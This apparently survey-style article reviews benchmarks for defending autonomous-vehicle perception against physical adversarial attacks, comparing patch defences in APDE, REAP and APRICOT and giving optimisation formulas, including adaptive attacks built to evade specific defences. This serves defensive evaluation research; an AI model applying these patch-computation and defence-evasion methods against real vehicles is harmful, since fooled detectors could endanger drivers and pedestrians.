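# Benchmarks for defences against physical adversarial attacks on autonomous vehicles

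## Physical attacks on driving perception, defences against them, and benchmarks

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the world, or to what a sensor receives from it, that causes an error in a machine's perception. Examples include a sticker on a stop sign, a pattern projected onto the sign, and a translucent film over the camera lens. Digital attacks edit the pixels of an image after the camera has stored it. Work on both kinds goes back to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny calculated changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Road vehicles soon became a popular test case because they depend on neural networks to find signs, lanes and pedestrians, and because road signs are easy to reach.

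A defence is any method meant to keep perception or driving correct under attack. It may change the model, filter its inputs or check its outputs. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, but have tested them on different images, against different attacks and with different measures of success, so the published results can rarely be compared. A benchmark, a test that everyone runs in the same way, would allow comparison. Whether one exists for physical attacks on vehicles depends on what a benchmark must cover, which depends on how the attacks work.

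### From the sign to the brakes

Most driving systems process a stop sign in much the same order. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) assembled a typical pipeline from existing components. A camera records the road as a stream of frames. For each frame, a neural network called a detector locates objects and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. The software then drops the boxes with low scores.

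The list then goes to a tracker. Wang and colleagues used one with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where a known object should appear in the next frame and corrects the prediction with the new detection. A sign that the detector misses for a frame or two therefore stays on the tracker's list. Next, a planner turns the tracked objects, the lane and the traffic rules into a path and a speed. Wang and colleagues used the planner from Apollo, the driving software made by the Chinese company Baidu. Last, controllers convert the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands.

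An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, optimised to make a vision model err when it appears in view. A patch on a sign changes the light that reaches the camera, so the attacker never has to touch the car. The detector returns a wrong list of objects, and the tracker, planner and controllers then work as designed, but on wrong information.

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, such as a stop sign, while an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes posters that blend into the road surface and cause detectors to report obstacles on empty tarmac.

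Researchers can measure an attack's effect at the component level, on the output of one model such as the detector, or at the system level, on the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect, and its meaning depends on what counts as a trial. In the component-level figures of Wang and colleagues, a trial is a video frame. At the system level, a trial is a whole run of the car, and the attack succeeds if the car passes the stop line. The two rates can differ greatly. In their simulations, an attack that hid the sign in about 70% of frames caused no violations.

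Distance explains much of that gap. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres every second and needs around 15 metres to brake. Wang and colleagues began filming their printed signs from 45 metres away, which leaves the car a little over two seconds, or dozens of frames, before it must brake. If the detector finds the sign often enough in that time for the tracker to register it, the car can stop even if the patch hides the sign afterwards. An attacker therefore needs long unbroken runs of missed frames before the braking point, and a high average success rate may come from frames outside that stretch of road.

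A test can capture this only if it is closed-loop, meaning that the system's driving decisions determine its next sensor inputs. If a car brakes, for example, its next frames show the sign from a different distance than if it had kept going. Replaying a recorded video is not a closed-loop test, because the frames stay the same whatever the system decides. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the difference between component-level and system-level results as a central reason for running closed-loop tests on real hardware.

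A second common score for detectors is average precision (AP), which accounts for both missed objects and false detections; higher is better. Its variant AP@0.5 counts a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover. AP reflects false detections that ASR can miss. For example, a defence that makes the detector report signs everywhere will defeat a hiding attack and lower the ASR, but the false detections will also lower the AP.

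### How an attacker computes a patch

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, divide a physical attack into four steps: compute the pattern digitally, manufacture it, let a sensor capture it, and so attack the model. Nearly all the mathematics sits in the first step. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give the optimisation problem in a form that, slightly simplified, reads:

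δ* = arg min over δ of { average over x and t of L( f(A(x, δ, t)), y ) + λ · TV(δ) }

Here δ is the patch, x is a training picture, and y is its correct label. A applies a random transformation t to the patch and places it in the picture, and f is the detector under attack. The loss L is typically the detector's confidence in the object, so for a hiding attack a lower value means a stronger patch. The attacker's program starts from noise, calculates which small change to each pixel of the patch would lower the total loss, makes those changes, and repeats.

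Averaging over t, which Athalye and colleagues introduced as expectation over transformation, helps a patch that works on screen also work on the street. Without it, a patch may work from one viewpoint and fail from a slightly different one. For SLAP, a 2021 attack that projects a pattern onto stop signs, the designers varied the viewing angle by up to 30 degrees in each direction, the brightness by up to 13 steps on a scale of 255, and the size of the sign from 25 to 90 pixels, according to Wei, Tang and colleagues. Such ranges are the designer's guess at the conditions on the road. The set of conditions under which a finished attack actually succeeds, including distance, angle and light, is called its operational envelope and has to be measured in physical tests.

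Two penalties keep the pattern manufacturable. Total variation, TV(δ), sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, and its weight λ sets how strongly it penalises rough, noisy textures, which look conspicuous. Many attackers add a non-printability score, which sums the squared distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce. Many problems still arise between the digital design and the camera image. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues, 2024) lists colour loss in printing, misplaced stickers, changes of light and background, and the shifting angle of the target as the vehicle moves.

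All of this assumes access to the detector f. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model fully and can compute the gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but can query the target repeatedly and adjust the patch based on its outputs. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, computing the patch on one model and using it against another in the hope that both share the weakness. Commercial driving systems are mostly closed, so an outsider attacking a real car usually has to use a black-box attack. White-box tests are still useful because they come closer to the worst case.

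### Families of defence

Adversarial training includes attacked images with their correct labels in the training data, so that the model learns to classify them. Rao and colleagues found that a model trained on patches in fixed positions remained vulnerable to patches whose position the attacker had also optimised, so they moved the patches around during training. Adversarial training requires a lot of computation and generally lowers accuracy on clean images.

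Another family of defences tries to find the patch and remove it before the detector runs. SAC uses a segmentation network to outline the suspicious region, completes the outline to a plausible patch shape and masks it. Jedi looks for regions of unusually high entropy, roughly those with too much unpredictable detail. Ad-YOLO instead adds "patch" to the classes that the detector can report, without altering the image. These methods rely on patches looking different from their surroundings, and attackers have responded with patches shaped like dogs or cartoon figures. A false alarm may also erase part of a genuine sign.

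Generative cleaning goes further and repaints the image. DIFFender adds random noise to the image, then restores it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The model restores adversarial regions differently from ordinary ones, and this difference shows where the patch is. The model then fills that region with plausible content. Speed is a concern in a vehicle, because the repainting has to finish before the car needs the result.

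Certified defences come with a proof that attacks within a stated limit cannot change the result. In derandomised smoothing, a well-known example, the defender cuts the image into narrow vertical strips, classifies each strip separately and takes a majority vote. A patch of limited width can touch only a limited number of strips. If the patch is 5 pixels wide and the strips are 4 pixels wide, with one strip starting at every pixel, the patch touches at most 8 strips. Each of those can at worst switch its vote from the right class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two, so a lead of more than 16 votes guarantees the result against every possible patch of that size. The guarantee does not cover larger patches or multiple patches.

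Consistency checks compare a model's output with other evidence. KEMLP, a system for recognising traffic signs, encodes simple rules, for example that a sign with the word "Stop" on it is a stop sign and that a stop sign must be octagonal. It can therefore overrule a classifier that reports a speed limit when the sign is octagonal and reads "Stop". The other evidence may also come from earlier frames, since signs do not appear and disappear from one moment to the next, or from a second sensor such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. However, Gupta and Passerone describe an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that deceives systems combining camera and lidar by keeping the false lidar data consistent with the camera image.

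Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) tabulate 31 representative patch defences in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, a survey they have since extended to 2025. Twenty-two of the defences, including all twelve certified ones, have been tested only digitally, not against real printed patches.

The other nine defences were also tested on physical patches, but only two of them, SentiNet and BlurNet, deal with traffic signs. Wei, Pu and colleagues note that digital patches are generally stronger than printed ones, because the camera degrades the pattern. A defence may still do worse against printed patches, because printing and blur also soften the texture by which several defences recognise a patch.

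An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. For instance, a patch can be optimised both to fool the detector and to keep its own entropy low. Defences that look strong against standard attacks have often failed against adaptive ones, including some defences whose developers had tested them against adaptive attacks of their own.

### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark needs a fixed task, rules for the attacker, shared artefacts (images, models, patches), metrics, and a protocol for running the test and reporting the result. The clearest example in this field is *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which covers small digital changes to images. The task is to classify images from public datasets such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker knows the model completely and, in the best-known version, may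 change each of a pixel's colour values by at most 8 steps out of 255. The shared artefacts include a library of defended models, and the metric is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

The protocol is AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune, each of which runs only on the images the earlier attacks failed to break. Any such test gives an upper limit on robustness, since a stronger attack might break more images. Croce and colleagues therefore invite adaptive attacks from outside and publish the lowest robustness figure anyone has obtained. They exclude defences that standard attacks cannot measure reliably, namely those with zero gradients, those that run an optimisation loop for each image, and those with random behaviour, such as a cleaning defence that adds random noise.

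The leaderboard lets the field track progress. Its top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had a robust accuracy of about 66.6%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 models from the leaderboard and reports 75.28% for the best one, but that model is less accurate on clean images than the best undefended model (93.6% against 99.5%).

None of this carries over to a sticker on a sign. Limiting the change in each pixel value to 8 out of 255 defines exactly what the attacker can do, whereas a patch can change a small area by any amount, and printing, weather and the camera lens then alter how it looks. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

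Standardisation, physical grounding and validation are separate properties of a test. A test is standardised if different groups can run it in the same way and compare their scores. It is physically grounded if it uses real attack objects recorded by real sensors, or digital copies checked against such recordings. It is validated if there is evidence that its score predicts the outcome it stands for, such as whether a car stops. RobustBench is standardised, but as a test for vehicles it is neither physically grounded nor validated. A single demonstration with a printed patch on a quiet road is physically grounded, but nobody else can repeat it exactly and nobody knows how well it predicts results on another car.

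Most test data for patches consists of image overlays, in which the researcher warps a patch and pastes it into a picture without modelling it as an object in the scene. Overlays are easy to make and share. Measuring how far they depart from reality requires matched captures, which pair a photograph of a printed patch with a digital or rendered image of the same patch from the same viewpoint.

### From no benchmark to several partial ones

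In 2022 Wei, Tang and colleagues wrote that there was "no benchmark" for comparing physical attacks. They said results were hard to reproduce because they depended on how the attack object was made, including factors such as the fabric or print quality. Results were also hard to measure, because stealth had no agreed metric and researchers relied on asking people. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), and added lighting, camera settings, small placement errors, cost and time to the obstacles to reproduction.

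Both surveys are concerned mainly with comparisons between attacks. The reproduction problem is just as serious when comparing defences. Stealth also matters, though less directly, because a garish patch is easier to find and mask than a natural-looking one, so the choice of patches can determine which defence performs best.

Several benchmarks now exist. APRICOT contains about a thousand photographs of printed patches. REAP renders patches onto more than 14,000 images of traffic signs, and PADetBench uses a simulator to run 20 attacks against 48 detectors. PAN collects human ratings of how natural attacks look in driving scenes. Zheng and colleagues compare 11 defences for pedestrian detection on 94,000 altered images, with a small additional test on 540 frames of printed patches.

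Researchers have continued to call for a common standard despite the existing benchmarks. Wei, Pu and colleagues still list standardised evaluation among the open problems in the extended version of their survey, and Gupta and Passerone complained in 2026 that studies of vehicle vision use different datasets, threat models and metrics. The dispute is now about what the existing benchmarks leave out. The largest omission is the vehicle's response, since all five score only a model's output or the attack's appearance, not whether the car stops.

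## Defences compared on digitally altered images

Designers usually test their own defences, mostly with image overlays, on attacks, detectors and images they have chosen themselves. Such a test can be sound and still produce results that cannot be compared with those in other papers.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the more careful tests of this kind. The defence adds small patches to the picture. One type, the canary, shows an object such as a zebra. The designers tune it so that the detector finds the zebra in an ordinary picture but misses it when an adversarial patch is close by. The software places canaries wherever the detector responds faintly to what might be a hidden person, and raises an alarm if the detector misses one. Feng and colleagues tested the defence against four attacks, with five detectors, on three public datasets and one set of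 physical images. Their score is F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that set off an alarm. An alarm warns the car about the picture but does not draw a box around the pedestrian, so the score cannot be compared with the AP of a defence that restores the detection. Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, a similar defence, were instead scored on how accurately they find patches.

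Even when tests use the same metric, the size of the patch can determine whether a defence appears to work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* with feature norm clipping (FNC), which caps the strength of signals inside the network because patches tend to produce unusually strong ones. They first used square patches with sides a fifth as long as the diagonal of the box around the person, a size taken from earlier work. Against every patch of that size, the detector had an AP above 53 with FNC, compared with 37.3 without it. When they made the sides one and a half times as long, patches computed against FNC reduced the defended detector's AP to the level of the undefended one's.

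### Eleven defences on the same pictures

Zheng and colleagues removed these differences in their benchmark, Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE), by fixing the task, the pictures and the placement of the patches. They ran eight attack methods against each of 11 detectors, which gave 88 patches, and five other methods against one or two detectors each, which gave six more. They pasted each of the 94 patches into 1,000 pictures from INRIA-Person, a collection for pedestrian detection, and COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The hiding attacks place the patch on every person in the picture, while the appearing attacks place it at a random spot in a picture without people.

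For the main test, Zheng and colleagues computed the patches with full knowledge of the detector but without accounting for the defence. The results below are for hiding attacks and are averaged over the 11 detectors, except in the last column, which gives the lowest AP for any pairing of attack and detector.

| Defence | AP on clean images | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
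| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | not given |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The three leading defences work in different ways. NutNet uses a network trained to reconstruct only ordinary images, so the areas it reconstructs badly are probably patches. PAD uses a general-purpose segmentation model to look for regions that do not belong to their surroundings. NAPGuard is a detector trained on patches, including natural-looking ones. Their mean scores are within 0.6 points of each other, which is too close to rank them, but their worst-case scores differ by up to 15 points. The worst case matters because an attacker who can choose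 the patch will use the one that the defence handles worst.

The defence that did best on average reduced accuracy on one detector, YOLOv7. Without a defence, YOLOv7 resisted the patches fairly well, with a mean AP of 65.14. This fell to 63.66 with NutNet and 56.53 with DIFFender. A carmaker whose detector resists patches better than the average in this test could therefore lose accuracy by adding even the top-ranked defence.

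The top-ranked defences were similar for appearing attacks. Here AP measures how often the detector reports people who are not there, so lower is better. Zheng and colleagues tested a patch computed on YOLOv2 against six detectors, and both NutNet and PAD reduced AP to zero on all six. Ad-YOLO raised AP slightly on five of them because it still detected the patch as a person.

Defences can also reduce detection accuracy on images that contain no attack, which are nearly all the images a car takes. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard barely changed clean AP. LGS, which looks for regions where pixel values change sharply, and DIFFender each lowered it by about six points on average, and DIFFender lowered it by 16 on one detector. These figures cover only the detection of people, so a defence that blacked out a speed limit sign by mistake would not score any lower.

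The defences also differ in speed. SAC needed 44 milliseconds per image and NutNet 71, while PAD needed about 30 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers roughly one metre in 71 milliseconds and 400 metres in 30 seconds, so PAD is unusable on the road in this form despite its high score. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, propose rating defences on real-time capability, resource efficiency, adaptability to new threats and interpretability. They observe that most current benchmarks are tailored to standard image tasks, where speed matters less.

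### Finding the patch and protecting the person

It seems natural to judge a patch-removing defence by how well it outlines the patch. The usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of patch pixels that the defence masks, FP the number of other pixels it masks, and FN the number of patch pixels it misses. Suppose a patch covers 100 pixels. A mask that covers the whole patch and 100 pixels of background removes the attack and scores 100/200, or 0.5. A mask that covers half the patch and no background leaves half the pattern in place, but also scores 0.5 (50/100).

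In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a defence that located patches less accurately sometimes protected detectors nearly as well as a more accurate one, or better. Against AdvPatch, a standard attack that hides people from detectors, NAPGuard's masks had an IoU of about 65% and the defended detectors had an AP of 74.4. NutNet's masks had an IoU of only 21%, but the AP was 72.3. Against TC-EGA, a method for computing patterns that repeat across cloth, NutNet's masks were again less accurate, but its AP was 12 points higher than NAPGuard's. The defences also found large patches more easily than small ones, but were less effective at keeping people detectable when the patches were large. One likely reason is that blacking out a large patch also blacks out much of the person.

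Natural-looking patches are weaker attacks but harder to defend against. With dog-shaped patches from two generative methods, the undefended AP was above 70. None of the six defences in this comparison raised it by more than 14 points, and SAC changed it by less than a quarter of a point. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency content between natural and garish patches, although earlier researchers had attributed the difficulty to natural patches having less of the high-frequency texture that makes other patches conspicuous. Measured by a statistical distance between sets of images, the garish patches were close to one another, but the natural ones were far from them and therefore from what a trained defence had learned to recognise.

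That explanation fits the results they got after retraining three of the defences on their own dataset. Average AP rose by 15 points. Against AdvCloak, an attack they had excluded from the training data, SAC rose from 4.2 to 71.3, but Ad-YOLO only from 18.3 to 22.4. SAC's low place in the table may therefore reflect its training data more than its method.

### Certified defences

The two certified defences in APDE needed a separate test because their proofs hold only for patches of limited number and size. Zheng and colleagues used one attack, T-SEA, with one, two or three patches. With one patch, the YOLOv3 detector had an AP of 32.2 undefended, 68.5 with DetectorGuard, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet, which is not certified. ObjectSeeker's AP barely fell when a second patch was added, but it tries out possible patch locations, so its computation grows exponentially with the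 number of patches.

The comparison is a little unfair to the certified defences, because a proof also covers patches nobody has computed yet, while NutNet's score of 87.4 applies only to the T-SEA patches in the test. A fairer comparison would set the guaranteed score of a certified defence against the score of an uncertified one under the strongest attack anyone can devise for it. The guarantee would still involve a considerable loss of about 18 points of AP against an ordinary attack.

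### From pedestrians to driving

Every image in APDE is 416 by 416 pixels. At that width, a camera with a 60-degree field of view would show a 75-centimetre stop sign 45 metres away as about six pixels across. Most of the people in the test images appear much larger than that. The images are also unconnected stills, so the benchmark cannot test trackers, and it has no tasks involving signs or lanes.

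APDE includes a small physical test, for which Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 of the patches with an iPhone, producing 540 frames at distances up to 9 metres and under five levels of light. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60 to 85 over that range. Defences that had done well on the overlays generally did well again, except PAD, which often mistook people for patches and erased them. The short range limits what the test can show about driving, because every frame shows a pedestrian closer than the roughly 15 metres a car needs to brake from 30 miles per hour. Zheng and colleagues leave attacks printed on clothes or cars to future work.

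Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, chose two tasks closer to real driving. The first was to find stop signs in still pictures with the detector YOLOv8, and the second was to estimate the distance to the car in front from recorded driving video, using the neural network from OpenPilot, a production driver-assistance system made by Comma.ai. For the distance task, they altered the pixels in the region of the leading car, frame by frame. Their strongest attack, Auto-PGD, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error.

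The table gives the average error in metres under Auto-PGD for near and far cars. The error is positive when the model places the car too far away and negative when it places the car too close.

| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | none |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | about 20 ms |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.87 | 0.94 | about 20 ms |
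| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 | −21.25 | about 20 ms |
| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 | none |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 | 1–2 s |

A 34-metre error in the estimated distance to a car less than 20 metres ahead could delay braking until too late. Three of the defences cut the error to about 5 metres, but each has a drawback. A car at 30 miles per hour would travel 13 to 27 metres while the diffusion repair runs. Randomisation badly distorts the estimates for distant cars. With plain random noise, which had moved the undefended estimate by only 14 centimetres at 60 to 80 metres, the randomised estimate was 24 metres too short, which a driver would experience as braking for no reason.

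Adversarial training adds no computation at run time and looks the most practical defence, a view Chen and colleagues share. But under random noise, the adversarially trained model underestimated far distances by an average of 43 metres, although its average errors at those distances stayed below 1.5 metres under the other attacks. The averages in the table are of signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the typical error in a single frame may be larger.

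The stop sign results are harder to interpret. Random noise cut the detector's AP to 70.5, while Auto-PGD left it at 95.1. An optimised attack that does less damage than noise was probably limited to smaller image changes or poorly configured, so withstanding it is weak evidence that a defence works. The most relevant attack here is RP2, which computes stickers that stay within the surface of a sign. Under RP2, the undefended detector's AP was 89.0. Blurring raised it to 89.5 and diffusion repair to 93.7, but mixed adversarial training lowered it to 82.0. A model trained only on RP2 examples did worse still against a different attack, with an AP of 40.8 compared with 72.7 for the undefended model.

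These tasks are more relevant to driving than detecting pedestrians in snapshots, but the attacks were still digital, and the model's errors did not affect what the video showed next. Chen and colleagues also describe no attack aimed at the defended models. Meanwhile, research on detecting people has begun to use driving scenes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares attacks on ordinary detectors and on models that combine vision with language. Its 331 main test images come from general collections, and 999 images from Waymo, the robotaxi company, form a separate set.

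### Attackers who know the defence

A defence is a computer program, and an attacker who has it can include it in the calculation of the patch. In the notation of the earlier formula for δ, the attacker replaces the loss with:

L( f(D(A(x, δ, t))), y ) + μ · s(A(x, δ, t))

D is the defence's cleaning step, s is the defence's confidence that the picture contains a patch, and μ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. Minimising the expression produces a patch that survives the cleaning, escapes notice, or both. It is reasonable to assume an attacker who knows the defence, because researchers often publish their code and others can sometimes reverse-engineer a product's software.

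In the late 2010s, image-classifier defences that had withstood all the standard attacks failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified a common cause, which they called obfuscated gradients. Some defences contain a step that makes it hard to calculate how changing a pixel affects the output. The usual attack then fails and the defence looks strong, although the harmful inputs still exist. An attacker can often find them by replacing that step with a smooth approximation or, if the step is random, by averaging over many runs.

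The same problem affects how to interpret the adaptive results in APDE. Zheng and colleagues examined ten defences under adaptive attack. For five, they reused attacks described in the papers that introduced the defences, and for the rest they wrote new ones. For example, they added the outputs of Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard to the loss, and trained smoother patches against LGS. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD held up well. They attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, through which gradients are hard to obtain, and DIFFender's relative resistance to its randomness. Both explanations describe obstacles to one way of attacking, so a better attack may overcome them. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness for a related reason.

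Jedi looks for unpredictable detail and Zmask for abnormally strong signals inside the network. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch needs these properties to work, so suppressing them weakens the attack. The argument is plausible for small patches. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a larger area by printing the pattern on a whole shirt and pair of trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. Each frame counted as one trial, and the attack succeeded if the detector returned no sufficiently confident and well-placed box for the person.

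Clothes with a pattern computed against the undefended detector hid the wearer in 96% of frames, but in only 5% when the detector was adversarially trained. When Zhang and colleagues computed a new pattern against the trained detector, the rate rose to 77%. They then optimised one set of clothes jointly against the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and FNC. It succeeded in at least 64% of frames against each of the nine defences they tested, seven of which were not used in the optimisation. The rate against Jedi was 87.5%, although Jedi had performed best against the same pattern in the digital test. Every set of clothes succeeded exactly as often against SAC and NAPGuard as against no defence, which suggests that neither detected the clothing as a patch. NAPGuard was one of the three leading defences in APDE.

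A fixed collection of patches cannot provide this kind of test, because its makers computed the patches before newer defences existed. A developer can also train on the public part of the collection, as SAC's jump after retraining shows, and good results on its test images may then be weak evidence of how the defence handles new patterns. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained the YOLOv10 detector on patches and computed new ones against the hardened detector. Each round of training helped, but patches from a later round still exposed weaknesses, and the detector recovered only part of its normal performance.

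Training against one shape of attack can also help against another. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used patch-based adversarial training and improved detection accuracy by 29.7% over earlier defences against one printed-texture attack. This is encouraging, but an attacker can compute another texture against the new model. The result of an adaptive test also depends on the attacker's skill. Feng and colleagues, for instance, gave their attacker all the code and every canary and tested 688 examples. They concluded that attackers could not "completely bypass" the defence, which does not rule out substantial partial success.

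Designing a new digital attack for each defence takes computing time and some ingenuity. A physical attack also requires making a new object. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had to print and tailor four sets of clothes to target three models separately and then together.

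## Benchmarks made from photographs and simulators

Few research groups can print and photograph new attack objects for every defence they test, so several benchmarks supply the test scenes. APRICOT contains photographs of printed patches, while REAP draws patches onto photographs of real road signs. CARLA-GEAR, DCI and PADetBench take their scenes from a driving simulator. All five test perception on supplied images, not in a closed loop.

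### Photographs of printed patches

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) collected 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. They designed each patch as an appearing attack, meant to make one of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD or RetinaNet) report one of ten objects, such as an apple, a clock or a person. They printed the patches on matte card, 10 inches (25 cm) across, and gave three each to 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in at least five public places. The volunteers varied the distance, angle and setting as they liked, and nobody measured the conditions. Annotators estimated the viewing angles by eye and put only 1.5% of the photographs at more than 45 degrees.

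Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the patches into COCO pictures to compare how well they work digitally and in print. Each trial is one picture, and the attack succeeds if the detector produces a detection that overlaps the patch, is of suitable size and has a confidence above 0.3. The table gives white-box success rates for the object the attacker intended and for any object.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, printed | Any object, pasted | Any object, printed |
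|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing may not explain all of these drops, because the patches also differed in size. The pasted patches filled 5 to 25% of the picture, while the printed ones usually filled about 2%. Among pictures where the patch filled less than a tenth of the image, the Faster R-CNN patches caused the intended object to be detected in 15% of photographs but only 7% of overlays. The detection rate for any object still fell, from 80% in overlays to 41% in photographs. APRICOT therefore cannot separate the effect of printing from the effect of distance without matched captures.

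For one of the benchmark's baseline defences, Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to find patches using only pasted ones. It reached an AP@0.5 of 94.3 on the photographs, which suggests that a defence can be trained without the expense of printing thousands of patches. A control model trained on patches of random noise reached 93.6, so the defence had probably learned to find colourful, textured shapes in general. The gap was wider when the models learned to detect only patches and no ordinary objects, at 73.9 against 47.8 for the control.

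They also tried defences that need no examples of attacks. One measured how much the detector's output varied when random parts of the network were switched off. Another relied on reconstruction errors, as NutNet does, but foliage set off false alarms. All these defences raise an alarm but do not restore the correct detection, and none was tested against an adaptive attack. Braunegg and colleagues expected that an attacker with access to the patch detector could probably evade it.

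APRICOT has little to do with driving. A 25-centimetre patch that takes up 2% of a typical phone picture is less than two metres from the camera, and most of the target objects belong in a kitchen or an office. The patches are also fixed, so using them against any newer detector is a transfer attack. In response to these limits, REAP was designed to let users replace the patches, and CARLA-GEAR was designed to include clean images of the same scenes, which APRICOT lacks.

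### Patches drawn onto real signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, kept the real street and simulated only the patch. They started from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 street photographs from around the world, and prepared 14,651 signs in 8,433 of them. Placing a patch on a sign takes five steps:

1. **Identify the sign.** The collection marks which pixels belong to a sign but does not give its type, so a separate classifier supplies it. The type determines an assumed real size, taken from US standards. A stop sign, for example, counts as 36 inches wide, which lets the attacker specify the patch in inches.
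2. **Find the outline.** Software traces the marked pixels, smooths out dents caused by labelling errors or objects in front of the sign, and fits an ellipse. If the ellipse fits badly, it fits a polygon instead. A person checks any sign whose shape disagrees with its type.
3. **Recover the viewpoint.** The software matches four points on the outline to the same points on a flat drawing of the sign. The four pairs determine a perspective transform, which tilts and shrinks the patch as the camera would. Triangles offer only three corners and get a simpler transform.
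4. **Relight the patch.** Each pixel value P of the patch becomes αP + β, where α adjusts the contrast and β the brightness.
5. **Blend it in.** The transformed patch replaces the sign's own pixels, with soft edges.

The software estimates α and β from the real sign's pixel values. It sets β to their 20th percentile and α to the difference between their 80th and 20th percentiles. If a sign in the shade has a 20th percentile of 0.1 and an 80th of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, then α is 0.4 and β is 0.1. A white patch pixel becomes 0.5 and a black one 0.1, which gives the patch the same muted contrast as the sign.

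An attacker can calculate gradients through the last three steps and use them to optimise a patch for the rendered scene. This makes REAP, unlike a fixed set of photographs, suitable for adaptive attacks. A developer can use the same gradients for adversarial training. A full run takes at most about five hours on one graphics processor.

To check the realism of the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four settings each, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs of matched captures. They then drew the patch onto each clean photograph and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch. The average error in placing the corners was 1.13 with the perspective transform, compared with 1.72 when the patch was only shifted and scaled. After relighting, the typical error in a pixel value was 0.11, or about 28 on a scale of 0 to 255.

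That is more than three times the change RobustBench allows an attacker to make to a pixel. Much of it may be an even shift in brightness, which should matter less than a calculated pattern. The test compared pictures, not detector outputs, so it cannot show whether the shift does matter less. Hingun and colleagues also chose the 20th percentile because it gave the lowest error on these same pairs, so the error on new signs may be somewhat higher.

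### How much the rendering changes the result

The attacks in REAP are white-box and aim to make the detector miss or mislabel a sign. The attacker computes one patch for each type of sign and uses it on every sign of that type, as someone distributing printed stickers would have to. Hingun and colleagues compared the results with those from a simpler digital test of the kind common in earlier work. That test pastes a drawing of a sign, with its patch, at a random place in a street photograph and rotates it by up to 15 degrees.

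The comparison uses REAP-S, a version that groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), counting only signs that the detector found when they had no patch. The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches and covers about 9% of a standard stop sign. The large attack uses two patches of 10 by 20 inches, which together cover about 37%.

| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, REAP-S | Large patches, simple test | Large patches, REAP-S |
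|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
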